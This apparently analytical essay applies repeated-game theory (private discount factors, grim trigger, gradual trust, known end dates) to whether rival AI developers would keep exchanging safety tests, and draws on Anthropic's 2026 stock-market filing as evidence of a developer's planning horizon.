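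These failures arise in a model that requires impatient developers to defect openly, even when they would prefer partial disclosure. Suppose they may start with partial disclosure, and that the payoffs against it are the same as against open defection, which are 1 for defecting and 0 for the other two actions. Patient developers can then play grim trigger while impatient ones disclose partially whenever that gives them a higher payoff. Checking each type's options shows that this is an equilibrium in all three examples, and that every pair that could cooperate under full information does so. The article does not include this case, but it notes that the difficulty disappears if strategies need only be rationalizable. The third action therefore rules out equilibria of a particular form, but not necessarily cooperation between patient developers.

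### How far rare doubts can spread

Maor and Solan cite a 2007 theorem by Weinstein and Yildiz that is a more serious warning, because a difference that appears only at a very high level of beliefs about others' beliefs can rule out conditional grim trigger.

This can affect even very patient developers. Suppose that A has λ = 0.9 and is certain that B is patient, certain that B is certain that A is patient, and so on for a hundred levels. At the last level, A imagines a developer that is certain its rival is impatient. That developer would defect, so a developer certain of facing it would defect too, and so on back to A. A therefore defects because it is certain that B will, even though a 6% chance of B cooperating would be enough for A to cooperate.

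The chain depends on developers holding wrong beliefs about each other's beliefs, and a common prior limits how often this can happen. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium robust if similar behaviour remains an equilibrium in every game that has the same payoffs with high enough probability, whatever the players' information. Some games have no robust equilibrium, but in nearly all games with two players, two actions and two pure equilibria (in which nobody randomises), only the risk-dominant equilibrium is robust. When developers choose between grim trigger and always defecting, cooperation is the risk-dominant equilibrium if λ is above 1/2.

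They also give a bound that applies directly to developers. Let q be the prior probability that at least one developer is below some level x, and let f be the belief threshold at x. If f is less than 1/2, the probability that both being at or above x is not common f-belief is at most

q × (1 − f)/(1 − 2f).

In the running example, the fraction equals (3x − 1)/(4x − 2). The table shows what this guarantees if there is a 95% chance that both developers are at or above x, so that q = 0.05.

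| x | Belief threshold at x | Largest multiple of q that can be lost | Cases in which both can cooperate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | No limit | No guarantee |
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 3.25 | 83.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 2 | 90.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 1.25 | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 94.7% |

The bound holds regardless of how the developers obtained their information or what they believe about each other's beliefs, provided that these beliefs come from a common prior. It applies to the most cooperative equilibrium, so the developers must still expect each other to play that equilibrium. There is no such guarantee at or below 1/2. In the e-mail game, for example, two developers at 0.45 never cooperated, even though A was patient 99% of the time.

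The common prior is essential. Kajii and Morris construct a case in which two people start from different probabilities. Both think an event is almost certain, yet it is never common p-belief, even for very small p. Each person's observation is always consistent with two possible states, and each person thinks the one closer to the event's failure is much more likely. Doubt then spreads along the whole chain, as it did for A. AI developers could be in a similar position if they started with different views of what their rivals are likely to know, and even two developers at 0.9 might then fail to cooperate.

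## Opening signals and gradual starts

In most of the cases where doubt prevented cooperation, the developers had to decide in the first round, at full stakes, whether to trust each other, and a single defection ended all further cooperation. A more cautious opening might work better. One developer could go first at its own expense, or both could begin with an exchange too small to do much harm.

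### One developer goes first

In Example 5.4 of their article, Maor and Solan show that players can sometimes cooperate from the second round when grim trigger cannot support cooperation from the first. Suppose both developers know that Developer A has λ = 1/2. Developer B has λ = 1/2 with probability p and λ = 1/4 otherwise, and only B knows which. A's belief threshold is 1/2, so if p is below 1/2, A is not confident enough to play grim trigger. B expects A to defect, so B defects too.

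The following strategies are nevertheless an equilibrium:

- A defects in the first round. It then plays grim trigger if B cooperated in that round, and always defects if B did not.
- A patient B cooperates in the first round, ignores A's opening defection, and plays grim trigger from the second round.
- An impatient B always defects.

B signals its patience by cooperating alone in the first round. The table gives the total value to B of each plan it might follow.

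| B's plan | Patient B (λ = 1/2) | Impatient B (λ = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperate | 2 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| Signal, then keep cooperating | 3 | 1 |
| Signal, then defect in round two | 2.5 | 13/12 ≈ 1.08 |

A patient B does best by signalling and then cooperating, and an impatient B does best by never cooperating. Waiting until after round two to defect does not help either type. (The article gives the impatient B a payoff of 2 for never cooperating, which is the value at λ = 1/2. The correct figure, 4/3, is still more than 13/12.)

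A has no reason to deviate either. In the first round, A does better by defecting whatever B does, and its choice doesn't affect later rounds. From the second round, A knows which type it faces. With λ = 1/2, it does better to cooperate with a patient B, while against an impatient B its best choice is to defect.

None of these comparisons involves p, so the equilibrium exists even if B is very unlikely to be patient. A risks nothing by waiting to see what B does. If B is patient, A gets a total of 7 and B gets 3, whereas each would get 6 by cooperating under full information, so the developer whose patience is in doubt bears the whole loss from removing that doubt.

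### How much a signal has to cost

The signal is credible because an impatient B that imitated it for one round would give up 1 to recover 3λ, which is only 0.75 at λ = 1/4.

Whether an opening signal can separate patient developers from impatient ones depends on S, the payoff from cooperating alone. The signal must lower the sender's payoff by at least 0.75 to deter an impatient developer (λ = 1/4), but by no more than 2, the value of later cooperation to a patient one (λ = 1/2). If signalling means testing a rival's public models and sharing the findings, with S = 0.75, the sender gives up only 0.25, and the impatient developer would send the signal too. If it means exposing an unreleased model, with S = −2, the sender gives up 3, and even the patient developer will not send it.

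A signal may also go out of date. In *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, Escobar and Llanes (2015) study a game in which one player's loss from contributing changes over time and only that player observes it. When the loss is high, the player stops contributing. Before the other player will resume, the first may have to contribute alone for a while, or both may have to wait. When the players interact very often, they lose little from these steps relative to what the steps achieve. A developer whose horizon shortens and lengthens with its finances might likewise have to prove its patience repeatedly, and would lose less by doing so through frequent small exchanges than through rare large ones.

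Example 5.4 also depends on A's patience being common knowledge. If both developers' horizons are private, a developer that signals may waste its effort on an impatient rival, and at full stakes it may prefer to defect.

### Starting small

One remedy is to lower the stakes of the opening round. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a long-term partnership in which neither partner is sure of the other. The partners set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Hua and Watson (2022) explain in *Starting small in project choice* that partners in this model and its 2002 sequel are either good, meaning they could cooperate under full information, or bad, meaning they could not. If the stakes start low enough, two good partners can always reach lasting cooperation, no matter how likely each thought the other was to be bad.

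In the running example, suppose the developers first hold a smaller exchange, in which every gain or loss relative to mutual defection shrinks to a fraction α of its full size. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 become 1 + 3α, 1 + 2α, 1 and 1 − α. If both cooperate, they move on to full exchanges under grim trigger. Otherwise both defect from then on.

Cooperating in the small exchange costs a developer α whatever its rival does. Against a cooperator it gets 1 + 2α instead of 1 + 3α, and against a defector it gets 1 − α instead of 1. In return, it has some chance p of having found a patient rival, with which it will gain 2 in every later round. A patient developer joins if

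p × 2λ/(1 − λ) ≥ α.

An impatient developer could join, then defect in the first full exchange and gain 3 there. It does so if

p × 3λ > α.

If α equals p, these conditions become λ ≥ 1/3 and λ > 1/3. Every developer that could cooperate under full information then joins, and nobody else does. A first exchange of the right size therefore restores all the cooperation lost because discount factors are private.

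If a rival's λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the right size is 2/3, which is the probability that the rival's λ is at least 1/3. The table shows what happens with other sizes.

| Size of first exchange (α) | Lowest λ that joins | Lowest λ that cooperates at full stakes | Pairs that keep cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 33% |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 40% |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 44% |
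| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 1 (no small start) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |

If the first exchange is too large, some patient developers stay out. If it is too small, some developers join only to defect in the next round. Their presence makes the first full exchange risky and deters others that would have cooperated.

The same method rescues the closely matched developers of Example 5.5, which could not cooperate below 1/2 even though each knew the other's λ almost exactly. A developer at 1/3 gives its rival an even chance of being at least as patient, so a half-size first exchange brings the cutoff back down to 1/3. For other payoffs, the right size is

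α = p(T − R)/[p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)].

With S at −2 and λ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, nobody cooperated at full stakes. A first exchange at 0.4 of full size would let everyone with λ of 1/3 or above cooperate.

Real developers would find these conditions hard to meet. They would have to agree in advance on the size of the first exchange, which requires similar views of p. They would also have to be able to reduce the temptation to defect along with what they give up by cooperating.

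### Why the stakes may have to rise slowly

In the calculation above, a developer that plans to join and then betray its rival may find that the rival has already defected. If the developer can be sure that its rival will cooperate, it has more to gain by waiting for higher stakes. Hua and Watson study a case like this. In each period, a principal, such as a manager, chooses how large a project to entrust to an agent. The agent sees the size and then either cooperates with the principal or betrays it. Betrayal ends the relationship. Only the agent knows how much it would gain from betrayal.

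If the principal increased the size of the projects quickly, a bad agent would behave well until they were large and then betray. The principal therefore starts with small projects and gradually raises their size to the maximum, and different bad agents betray at different times. Cooperation is possible whatever the mix of agents.

In the running example, a developer facing a certain cooperator gains 3α by betraying now. If it waits one round, it gains 2α now and 3λα′ from betraying at the next level, α′. It betrays now only if

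α′/α ≤ 1/(3λ).

Exposing a developer with λ = 0.25 requires raising the stakes by at most a third per round, so going from a quarter of full size to full size takes five steps. At λ = 0.3, the limit is a ninth per round and the same increase takes fourteen steps, or three and a half years with a round every three months. Developers just below the full-information threshold are the hardest to detect because they have almost as much reason to keep cooperating as a patient developer.

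Blonski and Probst (2008) combined variable levels of trust with private discount factors. Maor and Solan describe this work as the closest to their own. Its players play a game related to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with several levels of cooperation, so they can build trust gradually. Blonski and Probst start from a simple information structure and look for the most efficient equilibria, while Maor and Solan consider only grim trigger. Much of the cooperation lost in Maor and Solan's examples may therefore come from restricting players to two strategies at fixed stakes.

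### Pretending to be patient

The stakes may also change for reasons outside the players' control. In *A Prisoners' Dilemma with Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Parilina and Tampieri, 2018), periods are randomly good or bad, and defecting is more tempting in bad ones. Patient players can cooperate in both kinds of period, mildly patient players only in good ones, and impatient players in neither. Each player knows only its own discount factor. The players first learn about each other for some time, then settle on a pattern of cooperation and enforce it with a grim trigger.

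Suppose the players learn about each other for only one period. If that period is bad, only patient players cooperate, so two patient players recognise each other and cooperate in every later period. If it is good, mildly patient players may also cooperate, to pass as patient. The players then cannot tell the two types apart, so even two patient players cooperate only in good periods afterwards. A stronger belief that the rival is patient can make this worse, because it increases what a mildly patient player gains by pretending.

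In Parilina and Tampieri's numerical example, the learning can last longer. The payoffs T, R, P and S are 12, 11.3, 5 and 3 in good periods and 16, 11, 10 and 3 in bad ones. Cooperating only in good periods requires a discount factor of about 0.12, and cooperating in both requires about 0.71. A mildly patient player, with a discount factor of 0.7, can pass as patient in the first period and then reveal its type by defecting in the second. This equilibrium requires, among other things, that each player thinks the other is about 4.5 to 7 times as likely to be patient as mildly patient.

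The pessimistic result depends partly on the assumption that a patient player cooperates in bad periods only if it is certain that the other is patient. A very patient player might cooperate despite some doubt, as very patient players do in Maor and Solan's model. The distinction between good and bad periods is still useful, because a developer that shares tests in a quiet month reveals less about its patience than one that shares them in the weeks before a major release.

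### Milder punishments

Grim trigger punishes a developer that defected out of doubt as severely as one that meant to exploit its rival. Chassang and Takahashi (2011) studied how robust equilibria in repeated games are to slight uncertainty about payoffs and, according to Maor and Solan, showed that grim trigger is not the most robust way to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The result does not carry over directly, because the uncertainty was about payoffs rather than patience, but it suggests looking at milder punishments.

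Suppose, for example, that a developer that defects alone in the first round can make amends by cooperating alone in the second, after which both cooperate. From the second round on, making amends is worth 3λ/(1 − λ) and defecting forever is worth 1/(1 − λ), so making amends is worthwhile if λ is at least 1/3. A developer with such a λ has no incentive to defect on a rival that it expects to cooperate, because defecting and then making amends yields 4 over the two rounds, while cooperating in both yields 3 + 3λ, which is at least 4.

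Under this rule, a developer with λ = 1/2 that cooperates alone against a patient but doubtful rival gets a total of 3.5, compared with 1 under grim trigger. It still loses if the rival is impatient, because an impatient rival would not make amends.

### Experiments with gradual trust

Experiments show that people use small first steps, but these steps can reduce the total gains from cooperation. For *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) ran 48 sessions with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. A sender chose whether to trust a receiver, who could then return the trust or keep more of the money. In the gradual version, the sender could choose no, low, medium or high trust. In the all-or-nothing version, the sender could choose only no trust or high trust.

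Each game had a 75% chance of continuing after every round. Receivers' payoffs also shrank by a third each round, which gave them an effective discount factor of 0.5. With that discount factor, a receiver interested only in money would eventually betray the sender. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust, and in one pair of treatments three more of the eight were computers that never did. The experiment therefore tested private information about trustworthiness, while everyone's discount factor was public.

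In the baseline treatment, a sender who chose no trust earned 24. A sender who chose high trust earned 56 if the receiver returned the trust and 0 if not. Low trust earned the sender 32 if returned and 20 if not, so it risked much less for a smaller gain. Kartal and colleagues scored each group by the share of the possible joint gain it achieved, from 0 for no trust to 1 for full cooperation.

| Treatment | Gradual | All-or-nothing |
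|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger loss from betrayal | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gain from returned trust | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gain, and three receivers in eight never return trust | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the differences in the top and bottom rows are statistically significant. Small steps helped when betrayal was common and trust brought little gain, because senders in the all-or-nothing version then mostly refused to trust. In the baseline treatment, most senders would have trusted anyway, and starting small delayed the larger gains. Even where gradual trust helped most, it only raised senders' average result from a clear loss to roughly what they would have had by trusting no one.

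Receivers' behaviour also shows that a small test may reveal little. In the first round of the baseline gradual game, human receivers returned low trust 59% of the time but high trust 24%. In a questionnaire afterwards, many said they had imitated the trustworthy computer, hoping to receive more trust later.

Other experiments are more favourable to gradual starts. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* compared equal stakes with three schedules that started small and rose at different speeds. It reports that principals earned more under the rising schedules, taken together, than under equal stakes. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) let subjects divide the stakes between two plays of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their theory recommends a larger second play, though not too much larger, and Hua and Watson report that the subjects did start small to achieve cooperation.

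### From public models to unreleased ones

Testing each other's public models is an obvious first step for AI developers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Later exchanges could cover models shortly before release, and then models still in development. The same reasoning applies to arms agreements. According to a research-award summary on Grantome, countries often reach them in phases because a large agreement made quickly would be disastrous for a country that kept to it while the other cheated.

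Agreeing to the first step may be only weak evidence of patience. Suppose that testing public models puts at stake a quarter of what a full exchange would, and that a rival's λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By the calculation above, every developer with a λ of about 0.15 or more joins. Seeing a rival join then raises the probability that its λ is at least 1/3 only from 67% to 78%. If the publicity is worth more than the work, even the least patient developer joins, and the exchange provides no evidence of patience.

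A developer's response to the next step is more informative, because an impatient developer has less reason to continue as cooperating requires it to give up more. But if the next step is very large, an impatient developer may accept it to exploit its rival. A refusal may also have nothing to do with patience, as with the deal that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly reached in 2026.

A first exchange of tests can also show whether a rival's testers are competent and whether the tests work on another company's models, which is worth knowing before a riskier exchange. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, studied a similar practice, in which firms place a trial order to find out whether a supplier in a developing country can complete a large project. However, a highly competent rival may still be impatient.

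Developers could also share results first and methods later. A report of one jailbreak helps a rival fix one flaw, while the test suite that found it can help the rival with every later model. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) analyses repeated communication in which only one side knows how far their interests conflict. If the potential conflict is large, the stakes rise over time in every equilibrium it considers. *Selling Information* models an agent who can prove her competence to a firm. She sometimes does best by giving away part of the information at the start and selling the rest in small pieces. A third party allows her to obtain the information's full value.

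In the model, each developer loses all later benefits when cooperation ends. In practice, a rival that has received a test suite can keep using it, so the threat of ending cooperation is weaker after a developer has handed over its best testing methods. Sharing methods in pieces would leave each developer with something to withhold if the other defected.

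## What a planning horizon is for an AI developer

A developer will take part in these staged exchanges only if it values later rounds enough, which the model represents with a single number, λ. For a company, λ combines several factors that can change independently. The teaching site Game Theory 101 lists the time value of money, a player's impatience, and the chance that the game ends before the next period. λ also depends on the length of the period.

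Let r be the rate at which a developer discounts a payoff one round away, and h the probability that its dealings with the rival end before then. Its discount factor is

λ = (1 − h)/(1 + r).

With r = 0.05 and h = 0.1, for example, λ is about 0.86. Dealings might end because one developer goes out of business, leaves the field, or gets so far ahead that it no longer needs the other. What happens afterwards does not affect the decision to cooperate, as long as it would be the same whether or not the developers had cooperated.

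### Frequent exchanges raise λ

Suppose a developer values a payoff a year from now at half of the same payoff today. This developer is very impatient, since an investor with the same preference would insist on doubling its money every year. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) converts an annual discount factor for players who move K times a year by taking its Kth root. With monthly exchanges, the developer's λ is the twelfth root of 0.5, or about 0.94.

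| Time between exchanges | λ per round | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Three months | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| One year | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eighteen months | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Two years | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The same company could cooperate with a rival it barely trusts if exchanges were quarterly, but with no rival if they were two years apart. With monthly exchanges, its λ would fall below 1/3 only if it valued a payoff a year away at less than two millionths of the same payoff today. Ordinary impatience therefore rarely prevents frequent exchange. By December 2026, however, about 17 months had passed since Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, with no second round. At that interval, a developer with an annual discount factor of 0.5 is only just above the full-information threshold. Slow detection also lowers λ, because it lengthens the round.

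Benoît and Krishna treat payoffs as a flow, so defecting for one month brings a third as much as defecting for three. But some gains from defecting, such as getting a rival's test suite, are worth the same however often the developers meet. If the payoffs in the running example cover a quarter, cooperation is worth 2 more per quarter than mutual defection, or two thirds per month. At a λ of 0.94, all the future months of cooperation are worth about 11. A one-off gain larger than that would still tempt the developer to defect, even with monthly exchanges.

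A company may also be especially eager for whatever comes first, such as its next launch, and fairly patient about everything after it. *Repeated games with present biased preferences* (2007) studies players of this kind, who multiply all later payoffs by an extra factor, β. In the running example, they cooperate under full information if 2βλ/(1 − λ) is at least 1. A β of 0.1 raises the threshold for λ from 1/3 to 0.83. The paper shows that the payoffs such players can reach in equilibrium lie within those of ordinary players with a smaller discount factor, so a single lower λ can at least give an upper limit on their cooperation. Shorter rounds don't change β, but they make cooperation easier by increasing λ. At a λ of 0.94, β would have to be below 0.03 to prevent cooperation.

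A constant monthly risk that the game will end works much like impatience. Even if dealings have a 90% chance of ending within a year, they have an 83% chance of continuing through each month. This risk alone brings λ below 1/3 only if the chance of ending before the next exchange is above two thirds. Much smaller risks matter when exchanges are rare and cooperating alone brings a large loss. With S at −2, developers that knew each other's patience only approximately needed a λ of 0.67. If they met once a year and discounted money at 20%, any yearly chance of ending above 20% would put them below that cutoff.

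### A last round that both developers know

A known end date has a different effect from a steady risk of ending. Suppose two developers know that only eight quarterly exchanges remain. In the eighth, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. In the seventh, each knows that both will defect next time whatever happens now, so again neither has a reason to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to the sixth exchange and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this argument, called backward induction, in detail. It holds even if both developers have a λ of 0.99. More frequent exchanges raise a low λ, but here they only add steps to the argument.

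Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a slight chance that the other player won't defect in every round can make it rational to cooperate, and so can a belief that the other player sees such a chance. If players ignore small differences in their total payoffs, cooperating until the last few rounds of a long game is an approximate equilibrium.

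People sometimes cooperate even when they know which round is last, although backward induction predicts that they won't. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, subjects cooperated 21% of the time in games of exactly four rounds, and 38% of the time in games that had a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round and so also lasted four rounds on average.

### When each developer knows only its own end date

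A developer may know when it will stop cooperating but not when its rival will. For instance, it might have agreed to a sale or expect a comfortable lead after its next model. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) gives each of two players a leaving date that only that player knows. The game ends when the first player leaves, and there is no other discounting. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises its partner's by more. If the player loses 1 and its partner gains 3, the game has the same incentives as the running example.

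Suppose Developer A knows that it will leave after the next round. It will defect in that round, because it has nothing to lose afterwards. Cooperating now lowers A's payoff in this round by 1. But if Developer B plans to stay longer, B will respond by cooperating in the next round, and A's payoff in that round will be 4 instead of 1. A should therefore cooperate now if the chance that B is staying longer is at least 1/3.

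When the two players' departure dates are independent, Salmi finds that they can cooperate until the last round as long as the chance that both remain for another round is at least 1/3. The same condition applies to players who know neither date, so privately knowing one's own departure date harms cooperation only in the last round.

Cooperation is harder to sustain if both developers are likely to have the same end date. Let α be the probability that they do. Grim trigger with defection in the last round can be an equilibrium only if α is below 1/2. With α = 0.8 and a long game, a developer one round from its own end date sees only about a one-in-nine chance that its rival will stay longer. It therefore defects early, its rival expects this, and cooperation unravels as it does with a known last round.

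Salmi's main result is that another strategy prevents this unravelling for any α below 1, if the game is likely to be long. Under this strategy, each player starts to defect with some probability as its own date approaches. A rival with the same date would probably have defected by now, so each further round of cooperation is evidence that the rival's date is later. That keeps the chance of future cooperation just high enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

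The strategy also works when a single event will end the game for both players. Each player learns the event's date with probability α, independently of the other, and otherwise knows only that an end is unlikely in any given round. In the running example, Salmi's conditions imply that with α = 0.9, an informed developer cooperates for certain until four rounds before the last. With α = 0.99, it starts to randomise eight rounds before the last. If the event is two years away and the developers exchange tests every quarter, there are only eight rounds, and an informed developer defects from the start. With monthly exchanges there are 24 rounds, and it cooperates for certain in the first fifteen.

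Earlier work also found that slight doubt about when a game will end can be enough to allow cooperation. In *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games*, Renault (1997) gave each player an upper limit on the length of the game and some suspicion that the other overestimates it. Cooperation is then possible if enough rounds remain and the players discount future payoffs only slightly. *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* shows that players can cooperate even when they nearly always know the exact number of rounds, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels.

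Players can lose this protection as they learn. Salmi suggests that the result may not hold if the dates become more closely synchronised over time, or if players discover each other's dates by waiting. Salmi also cites experiments in which cooperation broke down earlier among subjects who had played similar games before.

### Whether automated AI research is a common end date

Developers might see the same event as the end of the race. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems improve AI systems. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If its rivals think similarly, they all expect the same event to end the race, and their private end dates are highly correlated.

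The event would be a last round only if cooperation had no value after it. That might be true if one developer gained a decisive lead, since a developer that nobody can catch has little to fear from a rival's punishment. But automated research might not produce such a lead. If two developers automate their research within a few months of each other, they may still be competing afterwards, with models that change faster and need more testing. A developer that expects this has a reason to continue the exchange.

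Two developers that both expect automated research in about three years, but don't know the exact date, face a rising h, which makes λ fall over time. Benoît and Krishna show that whether they can cooperate may depend on the value λ approaches. In their example, λ starts close to 1 and declines towards 0.5. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives 0 and cooperating alone gives −3. If betraying a cooperator gives 4, cooperation is possible. If it gives 5, the players defect from the first round, however patient they are at the start. The full-information threshold is 0.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so λ eventually falls below the threshold only in the second.

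In the running example, two developers can keep cooperating while λ falls, as long as it stays above 1/3. If both know that λ will drop below 1/3 by a certain time and stay there, backward induction starts from that point, so a horizon that will be short in three years can prevent cooperation today.

Developers that can reduce the depth of their testing gradually might keep some cooperation going when an all-or-nothing exchange would collapse. Benoît and Krishna cite a 1995 result by Bernheim and Dasgupta for games with a continuous range of actions. In these games, some cooperation can survive even as the chance of continuing falls to zero. The chance can fall quickly, as long as it falls appreciably more slowly than it would if it were squared every round.

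The chance of an ending may also depend on what the developers do. A developer that skips tests to train faster might bring a decisive lead closer, for itself or for its rival. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games where players' own actions can cause a permanent exit, and concludes that one can say little about how reputations form without strong assumptions about how exit happens. For AI developers, h may itself be a result of the race. A developer that expects its rival to race should expect less time to benefit from cooperation.

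Players who know when their game will end could still cooperate if they have a shared stake left at the end. Benoît and Krishna consider players who each put a small deposit into a fund at the start. The fund earns interest until the last round, and the players receive the money only if they agree on how to divide it. The threat of losing their shares can support cooperation throughout a long game with a fixed end, even if the fund is small compared with the total payoffs. Two AI developers would need an asset that kept its value after one of them had won, which is hard to guarantee if the winner gains enough power to ignore the agreement.

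Automated research looks more like a shared and growing risk than a common last round. It would become more like a last round if developers' estimates of its timing grew closer, which could happen as they watch one another's progress.

### What Anthropic's stock-market filing shows

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, contains some of the best evidence about a developer's horizon. Ordinary shareholders will have little control, because a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board, and a single share belonging to a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither the trust's shares nor the co-founders' share carries any right to profits.

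This structure limits the power of investors who want quick returns, so it removes one possible source of a low λ. Outsiders still can't tell from it how patient the founders and trustees are. They might be in a hurry for reasons unrelated to the share price, such as a belief that the next two years will decide who leads.

The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of this duty. Such a discount would indicate that they expect Anthropic to give up some profit, which concerns its payoffs more than its patience. A company can care about humanity's distant future and still defect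 today if it thinks a less careful rival would otherwise win.

Anthropic's finances can support opposite conclusions about its patience. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz estimates its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A company that signs such leases expects to operate for years, which suggests a low h. But Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the leases alone would absorb about six years of revenue. Anthropic therefore needs rapid growth to pay for them, and a delayed release could be expensive.

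Anthropic is not short of cash, however. By Mowshowitz's account, it has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. The opening example of a developer that needs a visible lead before its next funding round therefore does not describe Anthropic well in late 2026.

Mowshowitz also describes a disappointing quarter in which revenue grew by 45%, and links the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. If customers move that quickly, even a short lead is valuable, which raises T, the model's payoff from defecting on a cooperator. A patient company with a large T and an impatient one with a small T may both skip a test, so a rival that sees only the skipped test cannot infer λ.

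The pace of releases is better evidence of how long a round lasts. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and by late October customers had formed opinions of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. If developers tested each major release, a round would last a few months, which is short enough for λ to be high even at an impatient company. Each test would also be more urgent, because a result that arrives after the next release is much less useful.

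Anthropic's stated position on slowing down is also consistent with either a long or a short planning horizon. According to Mowshowitz, it will accept embedded evaluators whatever other developers do, but will follow the rest of the proposals for pacing frontier development only if the whole industry does. A patient developer that doubts its rivals would take this position, because cooperating alone would put it at a disadvantage. An impatient developer could take it too, expecting that the others will never agree. Accepting evaluators is better evidence of patience if Anthropic has to give something up now to do so, but outside testing can benefit it whatever its rivals do.

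The document is also addressed to investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. A rival that took the filing at face value might then underestimate how much Anthropic would give up to keep an exchange going.

Despite these limits, a public filing can help because everyone knows that everyone else can read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, since they may have to deliberate publicly before they act. Anthropic's rivals can now take its voting structure for granted when they reason about one another, but the filing gives Anthropic no comparable information about them.

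### A horizon that changes or that nobody in the company knows

Maor and Solan assume that each player has a fixed discount factor, λ, and knows it. A company's λ may instead fluctuate with its finances and its position in the race. Salmi describes a 1996 model by Baye and Jansen in which discount factors vary at random and players observe the current one before they act. Players cooperate when it is high, defect when it is low, and do not treat defection in a low period as a betrayal. This sustains high payoffs if low periods are very rare. It would be harder for AI developers to do this, because a rival can't see whether a developer withheld its results because of a bad quarter or to exploit the rival.

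A developer may also be unsure of its own planning horizon. Anthropic's founders, trustees, employees and investors may differ in patience, and their influence can change. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. A 2026 decision to share tests may therefore bind later leaders who would not have made it.

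In the thesis, Maor extends the main theorem to players who do not know their own discount factors. In the running example, the belief threshold becomes

f = 1/E[2λ/(1 − λ)],

where E is the average over the values that the developer thinks its own λ might have. Suppose a developer thinks that patient founders with λ = 0.75 and impatient investors with λ = 0.25 are equally likely to prevail. The two values of 2λ/(1 − λ) are 6 and 2/3, which average 10/3, so f is 0.3. A developer that knew its λ was 0.5, the average of the two, would need a probability of 0.5. Doubt about its own patience has made this developer more willing to cooperate.

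The reason is that successful cooperation gains 5 if the founders prevail and loses only 1/3 if the investors do. This depends on measuring payoffs as totals, which become very large for a patient player. With averages per round, the threshold depends only on the average λ and is 0.5 again. Totals can also lead to absurd results. For example, a developer that thought its own λ was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 would have an infinite expected gain from successful cooperation, so it would cooperate however unlikely its rival was to do so. For a company whose factions disagree, averages per round seem the safer choice because they prevent the most patient faction from deciding everything.

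With more than two actions, such a developer can be too confident in its rival's cooperation to cooperate itself. In one of Maor's examples, a third action yields a payoff of 10 against a cooperator and −10 against a defector, and a player's λ is either 0.4 or 0.8. If the player thinks there is a 20% chance that its λ is 0.4, it will cooperate only if it thinks its rival has a 15% to 97% chance of cooperating. Below this range, the player prefers to defect as usual. Above it, the player prefers the third action, because its rival is unlikely to defect.

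Maor's extension assumes that the developer learns nothing more about its λ during the game. In practice, the investors might win a boardroom dispute in the second year, and the developer would then stop cooperating. A rival that foresees this will be less confident from the start that the developer will keep cooperating.

### Different rates for money and safety

The model also applies one λ to everything a developer cares about. A company might discount revenue heavily while giving almost full weight to an accident ten years away. Suppose that half of the 2 that cooperation adds in each later round is money and half is greater safety, and that the immediate gain from defecting is all money. With λ₁ for money and λ₂ for safety, cooperation holds under full information if

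λ₁/(1 − λ₁) + λ₂/(1 − λ₂) ≥ 1.

A developer with λ₁ = 0.25 would defect if it cared only about money, but it will cooperate if λ₂ is at least 0.4. A rival that judges the developer's patience from its financial decisions alone could therefore be wrong.

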